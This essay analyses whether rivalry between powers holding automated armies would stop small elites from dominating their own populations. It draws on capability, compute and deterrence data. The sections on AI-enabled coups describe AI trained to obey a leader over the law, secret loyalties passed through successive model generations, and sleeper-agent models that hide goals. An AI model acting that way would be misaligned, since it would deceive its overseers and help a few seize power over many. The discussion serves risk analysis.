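# Whether rivalry between armed powers would stop an elite from ruling by automated force

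## How automated force could free rulers from the ruled, and how rivals might restrain them

Automated force means weapons, policing and surveillance that need few or no human soldiers, officers or officials. Examples would include drones that find and attack people without a pilot, and software that reads a whole country's messages and picks out the dissidents. Several writers have argued that such force would fundamentally change politics, because an elite (a small group that commands a state, a company or an army) could rule millions of people without needing many of them to cooperate. A hopeful reply is that more than one elite would own comparable machines, and their rivalry would keep any of them from ruling unchecked.

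### Why rulers have needed people

No ruler can police a country alone. Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, built a general theory of power on this in 1973. Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, lists the sources of power that Sharp identified: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors, material resources and sanctions. Sharp wrote that all of them "depend intimately upon the obedience and cooperation of the subjects". He counted people who merely put up with a ruler as consenting, along with those who support him. By his definition, a dictator whom almost everybody dislikes still rules by consent until enough people stop obeying.

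Soldiers matter most, since a ruler calls on them when everyone else has stopped cooperating. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that those people often have limits. Soldiers who can turn on a ruler are a check on him, but they guarantee nothing for the population. In 2019, amid a worsening economy and huge protests, the Sudanese Armed Forces deposed the dictator Omar al-Bashir, but the protesters did not get a democracy. The army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, agreed to share power with civilian leaders and then took all of it in a second coup in 2021.

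Coups are very rare in mature democracies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, gives the usual explanation that soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. An officer who wants to seize power has to guess what other units will do. He also has to reward his supporters. People back a contender because they expect to benefit if he wins, and they watch how he has treated earlier supporters, so even a dictator has to keep some promises.

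Officials can also check a ruler, though less visibly than soldiers can. They can interpret an order loosely, refuse it, or tell a journalist about it. They are also scarce, so governments often have legal powers that they barely use. A leader who wanted to enforce every rule against every opponent would not have enough inspectors.

Rulers also depend on workers and taxpayers. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes why it is in a government's own interest to look after its citizens, since healthier and happier people produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals depend less on their citizens and often become less accountable to them, a pattern that political scientists call the resource curse.

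The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this kind of dependence to explain why democracy spread. Dictatorship was the normal form of government for nearly all of the roughly five thousand years that states have existed. Democracy became common only in the last two hundred years or so, alongside industry. In their theory, elites resist democracy because it hands power to people who may vote to take their wealth, and they give way when they come to fear those votes less or revolt more. Industrialization had both effects. A car factory is much harder to divide up without wrecking it than a landed elite's estates, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also gained from having schooled workers, so some redistribution paid for itself. Meanwhile, people moved to cities, where crowds form easily, and states came to rely on mass armies whose conscripts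 could ask for something in return. The theory leaves out culture and cannot explain many historical cases alone, but it probably captures part of the truth.

### What automation would change

If the theory is even roughly right, full automation would undo most of these gains. Once machines do the work better and more cheaply than people, strikes would no longer hurt owners, and refusing to serve in the army would no longer weaken the state. Machines that can put down protests would remove the threat of revolt. Elites would also have more to lose from elections than industrialists did. In a world without work, most people would live on welfare payments and a minority on investment returns, which voters could redistribute with little damage to production. Schooling the population would no longer raise output. On this view, democracy flourished between industrialization and automation, when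 elites happened to need ordinary people. This forecast rests on two large assumptions, that the economic theory is right and that automation will strip human labor of nearly all its value.

In *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2014) reached a similar conclusion from the history of weapons. In the version that the news site Quartz published as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, he imagines a farmer with two weeks' practice with a gun shooting a mounted noble who had trained for war all his life. Once there were guns, military success depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Tanks and bombers did not change this, in his view, because they cost so much that guerrillas with cheap rifles could still outlast a rich country, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. Smith calls this People Power and acknowledges that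 it did not always serve freedom, since it also supported Stalin and Mao. But he argues that both still had to win people over to stay in charge, and that their regimes eventually softened.

Smith thinks the break comes when autonomous drones cost less than infantry at any scale. A regime with such an army could survive even if the whole population turned against it. The best part of the essay connects this to the more familiar worry that robots will take people's jobs. If they did, the rich would no longer need everyone else, but the poor could still demand a share of the income. If the rich also had robot armies, they would no longer fear the poor, and nobody could tax the rich. The essay's history is thin. Smith says only that the gun might have freed the European peasant, and he names the printing press, capitalism and the sailing ship as other possible causes. But his argument about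 the future depends on a weaker claim, that ordinary people's capacity for violence is one of the things that restrain rulers now.

The same reasoning applies to any large undertaking. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever wants something that big done has to persuade all those people that it is at least tolerable. Armies still rely on soldiers who can question an order, Amodei said in remarks reported by Business Today (2026). His concern, which The Decoder sums up as too few "fingers on the button", is that a single leader could in theory come to control 10 million autonomous drones.

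Forethought's April 2025 report gives the most detailed account of how an elite could get control of such force. The account rests on three risk factors, all of which assume AI far more capable than any available when the report came out. These systems would surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and could run robots able to replace soldiers and manual laborers.

The first risk factor is AI that is loyal to institutional leaders, meaning that it carries out the orders of one person or a small group even when they break the law. Developers could build this loyalty into a machine, whereas a human recruit's loyalty has to be earned and can lapse. This could happen without anyone intending a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a military to buy robots in a hurry, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief.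 The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that professionally trained humans are more likely to object to such an order.

Secret loyalties are harder to guard against, because the system appears to serve its institution while it works for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. He could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him and tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. An army that bought a later generation years afterwards could inspect it carefully, but the tampering would have taken place long before the army had anything to inspect.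 Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the deception that developers could train into models at the time as basic and easy to discover, but they worry that methods of hiding a loyalty may improve faster than methods of finding one.

The remaining factor, exclusive access, would be dangerous even if the army had no robots. A few people with far better AI than everyone else could secretly design and manufacture their own weapons, with no human workforce to notice or expose them. If the state had automated weapons, they could hack those instead. Forethought gives several reasons to expect access to narrow. Training costs are rising beyond what most organizations can pay, AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, and governments may merge rival projects for security.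 Inside the leading project, senior people could demand unrestricted use of the best systems and dismiss the human researchers.

An elite could seize power without automating or capturing the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Unlike past coup leaders, a ruler who seized power with human help could later replace those helpers with machines and would then depend on nobody.

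### The hopeful reply

Smith writes of Robot Lords in the plural. He imagines walled enclaves, guarded by robot armies, with a starving population outside, and he never asks what the lords would do about one another. Forethought comes closer to the question. If everyone had access to the most dangerous capabilities, the report's authors write, it would still be hard for a small group to take over a country, since different actors "could keep each other in check". They have in mind mainly rivals inside one country, which is also where most of their proposed safeguards lie. Applied to armed powers in general, the thought becomes an argument with four premises:

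1. Several powers will hold comparable automated force.
2. None of them will be able to conquer the others.
3. They will combine against any power that pulls ahead.
4. Their rivalry will restrain each of them at home, or give the population an ally.

Therefore no single group will dominate society.

The premise of comparable force (1) rules out the case that frightens Amodei most, in which one country's military has powerful AI and nobody else has anything equivalent. He compares that to a war between humans and mice. The hopeful reply relies instead on parity, a balance of forces in which no side can expect to defeat another without unacceptable losses. A smaller force can be enough for parity if it would make conquest ruinous.

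Parity is supposed to ensure that nobody can conquer anybody (2) through deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making it look too damaging to the attacker or unlikely to succeed. A country deters by punishment if it could devastate the attacker in return, and by denial if its defenses would stop the attack.

Forces do not stay equal, so the argument also needs a way to correct imbalances. The premise about combining (3) provides one, called balancing, which means arming or allying with others against the strongest power to keep it from dominating. In a bipolar world, which has only two powers, the weaker one can only arm because it has no one to ally with. Balancing through alliances requires a multipolar world, which has three or more powers of comparable strength.

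The last premise (4) combines two ideas, either of which could be true without the other. The first is restraint. An elite with a dangerous neighbor may have to govern more carefully than it would like, perhaps because unrest at home would be too risky while it faces an enemy abroad. The second is a cross-class coalition, in which one elite allies with a wider part of the population against another elite. The elite that allies with the population might be a foreign government that wants to weaken its rival, or a faction at home that has fallen out with the rest of the ruling group and looks for support among the public.

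### Dominating the world and dominating a country

The conclusion that no single group will dominate society could refer to either world domination or domestic domination. A group has world domination if it can impose its will on every other armed power, and domestic domination if it can impose its will on the population of its own country, whatever happens abroad.

Imagine two countries, Arden and Borland, with fifty million people each. Ten people rule Arden and another ten rule Borland. Each group owns an army of a million equally capable robots and the automated factories that repair and replace them. Machines also do the farming, mining and police work. Neither army could beat the other without losses its owners would find unacceptable, and both groups know it. George Orwell foresaw a similar standoff in 1945.

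All but twenty of the two countries' inhabitants live under a group they cannot remove, disobey or bargain with, even though the reply is right that nobody dominates the world here. If parity between the two elites failed and Arden's ten rulers conquered Borland, ten people would rule a hundred million. The number of people with no say would rise by ten, because Borland's former rulers would lose theirs.

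Logicians would recognize the slip as a confusion about the order of quantifiers. Write $D(g,p)$ for "group $g$ dominates person $p$", and leave the rulers themselves out of the count. A standoff between elites supports

$$\neg\exists g\,\forall p\; D(g,p),$$

that there is no one group that dominates everyone. This is perfectly consistent with

$$\forall p\,\exists g\; D(g,p),$$

that everyone has some group that dominates them. Arden and Borland satisfy both.

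Adding a third country does not change this. Suppose Corland also has ten rulers and a million robots, and Arden starts to pull ahead. Borland and Corland ally, and Arden backs down. Balancing has worked as the hopeful reply predicts, but the position of the people in all three countries has not changed. The premises of comparable force, failed conquest and combination (1 to 3) compare an elite's strength only with that of other elites, not with that of its own subjects.

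The two kinds of domination can also come apart the other way. A country might impose its will on every other power while its own citizens could still vote the government out. That leaves four possible worlds:

| | Populations can check their own rulers | Rulers dominate their own populations |
|---|---|---|
| **No power dominates the world** | Several governments side by side, each answerable at home | Arden and Borland |
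| **One power dominates the world** | An empire abroad whose citizens at home can still remove its leaders | A single worldwide dictatorship |

Amodei treats repression at home and power over other countries as separate concerns, which combine in the worst case into a global totalitarian dictatorship. Forethought warns that the leaders of a successful coup in the country at the frontier of AI might go on to control the rest of the world, so domestic domination could be a step toward world domination. 80,000 Hours stresses that this step might be a long one, since no institution today, including the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. It also notes that a sole world hegemon would face no external threats. Rulers with foreign rivals do face them, and the hope is that this benefits the people at home.

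For the people of Arden, that hope depends entirely on the premise about restraint and allies (4). Rivalry would restrain Arden's ten rulers only if mistreating their fifty million subjects weakened them against Borland, or if they believed it did. A cross-class coalition would form only if Borland's ten, or one of Arden's rulers who had broken with the other nine, wanted those fifty million as allies and were willing to give them a lasting share of power in return. Both conditions depend on what people can still contribute or threaten after machines have taken over the fighting, policing and production.

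## What counts as comparable power and whether it would last

The hopeful reply assumes that several powers will hold comparable automated force. When people call two countries level in AI, they usually mean that their best models score similarly on tests. The countries could also be level in the computing power that runs the models, in the number of weapons their factories produce, or in how well their armies would use all this in a war. Being level in one of these does not guarantee being level in the others.

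Suppose Borland's rulers download the same model that Arden's rulers use. Arden has twenty times as many AI chips, so it can run twenty million copies to Borland's one million. It sets most of them to designing weapons and searching Borland's software for flaws. Borland has better factories and builds ten drones for every one that Arden builds. That lead may well decide the war, unless Arden's copies find a way to take over Borland's drones, in which case the extra drones would be useless to Borland and might even help Arden.

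### The gap between models

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Epoch's direct comparison of China and the United States found a longer lag. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, and every model at the frontier has been American.

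On some measures, Chinese AI models have almost caught up with American ones. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), calls the gap in model performance "effectively closed" and puts the American lead in March at 2.7%. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. But the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

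CAISI's statistical method helps to explain how such results can all be right. It treats models like students sitting an exam and estimates an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta$ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\delta-\theta)/400}},$$

so 400 extra points of ability mean ten times the odds of success. When CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A difference of 460 points is about fourteen times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 should succeed about 7% of the time. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, DeepSeek V4 should manage about 88%. A large gap in ability is therefore easy to miss on an easy test.

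GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fits this pattern. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it solved 98% of a set of high-school competition problems, slightly more than Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. ExploitBench would matter more to an army, since it measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's engine into a working attack. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

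Results also depend on who chooses the tests. V4 is about two months behind the frontier by DeepSeek's own figures and about eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also suggests, based on private tests, that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

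The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed figures on cyber capabilities, which are closer to military use than what most tests measure. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the closed frontier. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single vulnerability. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as a model Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier.

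AISI's networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also declined to predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A later entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch uses a different method, so its estimate does not prove that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to assume that the gap will keep shrinking.

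These comparisons cover only models that testers can get hold of. A company or an army could keep a much better one to itself.

### Chips, factories and armies

The difference in computing power is far larger. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had been falling. Ownership is only a rough guide to who can use the chips, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on chips that other companies own.

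Whom we count as a power also matters. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. There may be several powers inside the United States, unless Washington can command those companies' chips in a crisis, in which case the chips belong to one power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else in AI development. That looks more like a bipolar world than the multipolar one that balancing through alliances needs.

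Forecasts of chip production suggest that China will not catch up soon. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates how much computing power Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce. Even on very generous assumptions about its factories, Huawei would produce 5% as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The article argues for keeping American export controls, so it may be biased, but Epoch reaches a similar conclusion using a different method.

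Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it projects that Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these figures give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would have eleven times the memory but would still produce only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power. The comparison leaves out other chipmakers and whatever chips China can import. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* shows a narrower gap in how fast chips move data to and from memory, with Nvidia's B200 not quite twice as fast as Huawei's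 910C.

A country with so few chips can stay within months of the frontier partly because it can train models with much less computing power than the leader used. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation, but labels the estimate speculative. The follower's models may also be cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a full attempt at one of its simulated networks at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Models that need less computing power let a country run more copies on the chips it has, but probably not enough to make up for a twentyfold shortage of chips.

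In manufacturing, however, China leads in robots, according to a summary of the Stanford index in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This lead is evidence about weapons only to the extent that the same factories and suppliers could make armed machines, and it doesn't show how many drones either side could build in a year of war. Robots also remain poor at physical work outside factories, with a success rate of about 12% on real-world tasks, according to the same summary.

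An army's skill is even harder to measure in advance. In May 1940 France had at least as many tanks as Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armor. Germany still defeated France in six weeks, partly because it massed its tanks in divisions with radios and close air support, an advantage that a comparison of factories would not have shown.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring a nation's AI power by its total computing power and by how many frontier models it has, in the newest generation and in earlier ones. They borrow the idea from air forces, where a small fleet of modern jets can beat a larger fleet of old ones. Their measures improve on counting chips alone, but they leave out weapons output and the ability to fight.

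### What a lag of a few months is worth

A lag in months sounds small, but its importance depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose that capability doubles every $T$ months, so that the leader's capability at time $t$ is $C(t)=C_0\,2^{t/T}$. A follower $L$ months behind has the capability the leader had at $t-L$. The ratio between them is

$$\frac{C(t)}{C(t-L)}=2^{L/T}.$$

The table shows the result for Epoch's average open-weight lag (4 months) and for its average and maximum lags between China and the United States (7 and 14 months).

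| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |
| 14 months | 2.2 times | 11 times | 16,384 times |

When progress speeds up, followers can stay the same number of months behind the leaders and still fall further behind in capability. Lyptus Research measured AI models' hacking ability by how long a task, in human working time, they could complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models lag by about 5.7 months, so the leading models could handle tasks twice as long. At the slower rate Lyptus found for the whole period since 2019, a doubling every 9.8 months, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.5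 times as long.

The formula needs a quantity that doubles, and not every measure of AI does. The frontier score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. On such a scale, a lag is a difference in points, and the ratio of two scores is meaningless. Converting points to months is also imprecise. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap for open-weight models would take nearly seven months to close, yet Epoch puts their average lag at four months. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps.

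A twofold lead in capability also does not mean a twofold lead in military power, partly because numbers can make up for quality. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple version of this during the First World War. If every machine on each side can fire at every machine on the other, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each machine multiplied by the square of their number. Doubling the quality of Arden's drones would therefore help it only as much as having 41% more of them. Even if each of Arden's drones were sixteen times as effective as each of Borland's, Borland's tenfold advantage in numbers would give it a strength of 100 against 16, and it would win with about 92% of its drones left. In real battles, the machines can rarely all fire at each other, which weakens the advantage of numbers, but the ratio of capabilities alone would still not determine the outcome.

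Because of thresholds, the size of a lead in capability can be a poor guide to the military advantage it gives. An AI model that finds nine-tenths of the steps needed to seize an enemy's drones may be militarily useless, while a slightly better model that finds the last step could win the war within hours. Where both sides can already destroy each other's cities, doubling one side's ability to do so may add very little.

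### How a leader could pull away

The argument that parity will not last usually starts with AI doing AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". In this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, progress no longer depends on the pace of human researchers, and whoever reaches that point first keeps getting further ahead. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons that could easily disarm everyone else, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, or missile defenses good enough to stop its warheads. The paper sorts experts' opinions but does not test them. It contrasts this view with a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will automate much human work but never let one actor prevail militarily over all others.

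Humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI's cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Computing power for training was growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of about three, and improvements made after training added perhaps another three. The paper rounds the combined growth to more than thirtyfold a year. It argues that once AI contributes about as much to research as humans do, total research effort will start growing at roughly AI's rate, and a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

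In one of the paper's thought experiments, the events of the century after 1925 take a decade. About 200 days would then have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, so a country seven months behind could have been learning about fission when its rival already had the bomb.

Exponential progress alone would not increase the ratio between leader and follower, although proponents of the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, expect it to widen any gap. If both sides follow the same exponential path, the ratio stays at $2^{L/T}$, where $L$ is the follower's lag and $T$ is the doubling time. The ratio grows only if the doubling time keeps shrinking or something holds the follower back.

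The simplest model with a shrinking doubling time makes the rate of growth proportional to capability itself, since better AI does better research:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=kC^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad C(t)=\frac{1}{k(t^*-t)}.$$

Here $k$ is a constant and $t^*$ is the moment at which the formula gives infinite capability. A follower on the same path, $L$ months behind, trails by a factor of

$$1+\frac{L}{t^*-t}.$$

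If the follower is four months behind, the leader is 1.3 times as capable a year before $t^*$, twice as capable four months before, five times as capable one month before, and about forty times as capable three days before.

Real growth can't continue to infinity, so chips, energy or the laws of physics would eventually slow the leader down. The follower would reach the same limits about four months later, and the ratio between them would fall back toward one. On this model, an intelligence explosion gives the leader a short period of enormous superiority. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to use that period to conquer or disarm its rivals, sabotage their data centers, or take resources they would need to catch up. Rivals who expected this might attack first.

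The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch's index has followed a straight line, which counts against an explosion in AI capabilities, though an index built from tests could hide one. In hacking, however, the doubling time has shortened.

A country might also come to dominate by growing faster than the rest of the world, without an especially large lead in AI. Tom Davidson has worked on this possibility at Forethought. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and robots building more robots let its economy double every year. If nobody else grew, it would produce 90% of the world's output in under five years. If everyone else doubled every two years, it would take about nine and a half years. At that point it could outbuild all its rivals together, even if its drones were no better than theirs.

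But if the rest of the world also doubled every year and started just a year late, the leader's share would rise from 25% to 40% and stop there. To outgrow the world, the leader would therefore have to keep growing faster for years. That could happen if growth speeds up with size, or if the leader refuses to sell its robots and chips. It is also unclear which country would lead. An explosion in AI research would favor the country with the most chips, currently the United States, while an explosion in manufacturing might favor China.

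### How others could catch up

Models are easy to copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 has caught up more in some areas than in others, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best models, but a rival could still steal a model after that access ended. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union test an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and enrichment plants. A thief who copied a model's weights would have an equal model the same day, but no more chips or factories than before.

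A leading country may also weaken its own advantage by selling technology to rivals. CFR warns that allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China could significantly erode the American lead. A government that wants to stay ahead has to resist pressure from companies that want to export, and possibly from allies that want the chips.

Physical bottlenecks can hurt either side. A shortage of memory holds Huawei back, but the leader needs electricity, cooling water, suitable buildings and skilled people, and some of these take years to add. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slowing as a country runs short of one input after another. They assume this shape rather than deriving it from data, so we cannot use it to predict whether the slowdown would come before or after the leader had a decisive advantage. In their model, an adversary can also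 attack the inputs, as Iran did when it targeted data centers with drones.

Diffusion may also strengthen rulers against their own populations. Arden needs a model close to the newest to keep up with Borland, but its secret police could probably read fifty million people's messages with one that is a year old. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

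Armies, finally, take time to turn new technology into something they can fight with. They have to test it, buy it in quantity, and rewrite plans and training around it. If the leader's army takes $D_1$ months to do this and the follower's takes $D_2$, the follower's lag on the battlefield is

$$L+D_2-D_1.$$

If a follower gets a model seven months after the leader but needs only 12 months to turn it into a weapon in service, while the leader needs 24, the follower fields the weapon five months earlier. Slow adoption by the leader can cancel a lead that looks large in the laboratory. Automated forces might shorten these delays, because a software update can reach a million drones overnight, while retraining a million soldiers takes far longer. An elite that had already replaced its soldiers could then turn a lead in models into a military lead much faster than any army has so far.

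## Whether comparable automated forces would deter one another

Suppose Arden and Borland stay evenly matched, with a million equally capable robots each. The hopeful reply still depends on its second premise, that neither can conquer the other. Equal forces do not guarantee this, because whichever side strikes first could win, like the first to draw of two gunfighters with identical pistols. Deterrence also works only if the rulers on both sides find peace good enough to keep.

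### Denial, punishment and the second strike

Let $V$ be what an attacker would gain by winning, $p$ its chance of winning, and $C$ what it expects the war to cost, whatever the outcome. If the attacker can otherwise keep what it has, attacking pays only when

$$pV>C.$$

Borland can lower $p$ through denial, for example by burying its factories or surrounding them with interceptors, or raise $C$ through punishment. Threats of punishment are hard to make believable. Retaliation would not undo the damage from Arden's attack and might bring on more, so Arden may doubt that Borland would retaliate. Denial mostly avoids this problem, since a country fighting off an invasion has an obvious reason to keep fighting.

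Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on the threat of punishment, because nobody has found a reliable defense against a large attack. The number of weapons a country owns matters less than the number that would survive an enemy's first strike. Strategists call the ability to devastate the attacker with the surviving weapons a second-strike capability. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this capability is a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

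Equal forces are neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. Suppose Arden and Borland each keep a hundred missiles in open fields, and each missile carries several warheads, so that one can destroy several on the other side. Whoever fires first wins, so each would be tempted to fire first in a crisis. If both moved their missiles to submarines that nobody could find, neither would gain by firing first, and Borland could be safe with ten submarines against Arden's hundred.

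### What changes when machines do the fighting

A ruler who loses a hundred thousand robots loses money and factory time, but no bereaved families turn against the war. The cost $C$ falls, so Arden's rulers might attack for a smaller prize or at worse odds. Lower casualties can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a crew had died, he would probably have found it harder to hold back. Losing machines instead of people makes it easier both to start a fight and to walk away from one, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. To deter by punishment, a defender would have to threaten what the attacking rulers still value, such as their factories, data centers and own lives.

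Lower costs also make disagreements about strength more dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon began his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* with a puzzle: war destroys so much that there should always be a settlement both sides prefer to fighting. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. Suppose Arden and Borland dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. Arden believes it would win a war with probability $p_A$, Borland believes it would win with probability $p_B$, and war would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$. Arden will accept any share of at least $p_A-c_A$ and Borland any share of at least $p_B-c_B$, so they can divide the territory peacefully only if

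$$p_A+p_B-1\le c_A+c_B.$$

If Arden puts its chance of winning a war at 70% and Borland puts its own at 60%, the two estimates add up to 130%, which is 30 points more than is possible. If war would do each side damage worth 20% of what is in dispute, the combined damage of 40% is greater than that excess, so there is still room for a deal. If automation cuts the damage to 10% each, the combined 20% is less than the excess, and the same disagreement leads to war.

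Automation would probably widen the disagreement too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way spies count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. They also worry about secret cyberattacks. If Arden has planted a flaw in Borland's drones, it cannot reveal this to frighten Borland, because Borland would look for the flaw and fix it, so both sides would enter the crisis confident of winning.

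A million robots that run the same software could all have the same flaw, so an enemy might take over a fifth of them overnight, which no enemy has ever done to a human army. Each robot that Arden captured would leave Borland's army and join its own. If Arden captured 200,000, it would have 1.2 million robots against Borland's 800,000. By Lanchester's square rule, under which an army's strength grows with the square of its size, Arden would then be 2.25 times as strong as Borland. Capturing a third would make it four times as strong. Borland could protect itself by running different software in different units, or by cutting the robots' radio links so that no one could send them commands, though then Borland couldn't order them to stop.

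How often such attacks would work depends on the offense–defense balance, which is roughly how much an attacker has to spend to overcome each dollar of defense. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) think that AI favors attackers in biological warfare and in hacking power grids and water systems. The software that controls such systems can go unpatched for years because the equipment can't stop for an update or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome browser, to hold up better. Drones that an army updates every night might also hold up better than a water plant's software.

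Better AI on both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI and security, have described. Suppose Borland's software has 100 flaws and both sides search it with equally good AI, each finding any given flaw with probability $q$. Arden can exploit the flaws that it finds and Borland misses. On average there are

$$100\,q(1-q)$$

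of these. With weak AI, at $q=0.1$, Arden has 9 usable flaws. At $q=0.5$ it has 25, and at $q=0.9$ it is back to 9. At $q=0.99$ it has about one. But one flaw may be all it needs, and even at this point it has a 63% chance of holding at least one. The model also assumes that Borland fixes everything it finds at once, which operators of old infrastructure often fail to do.

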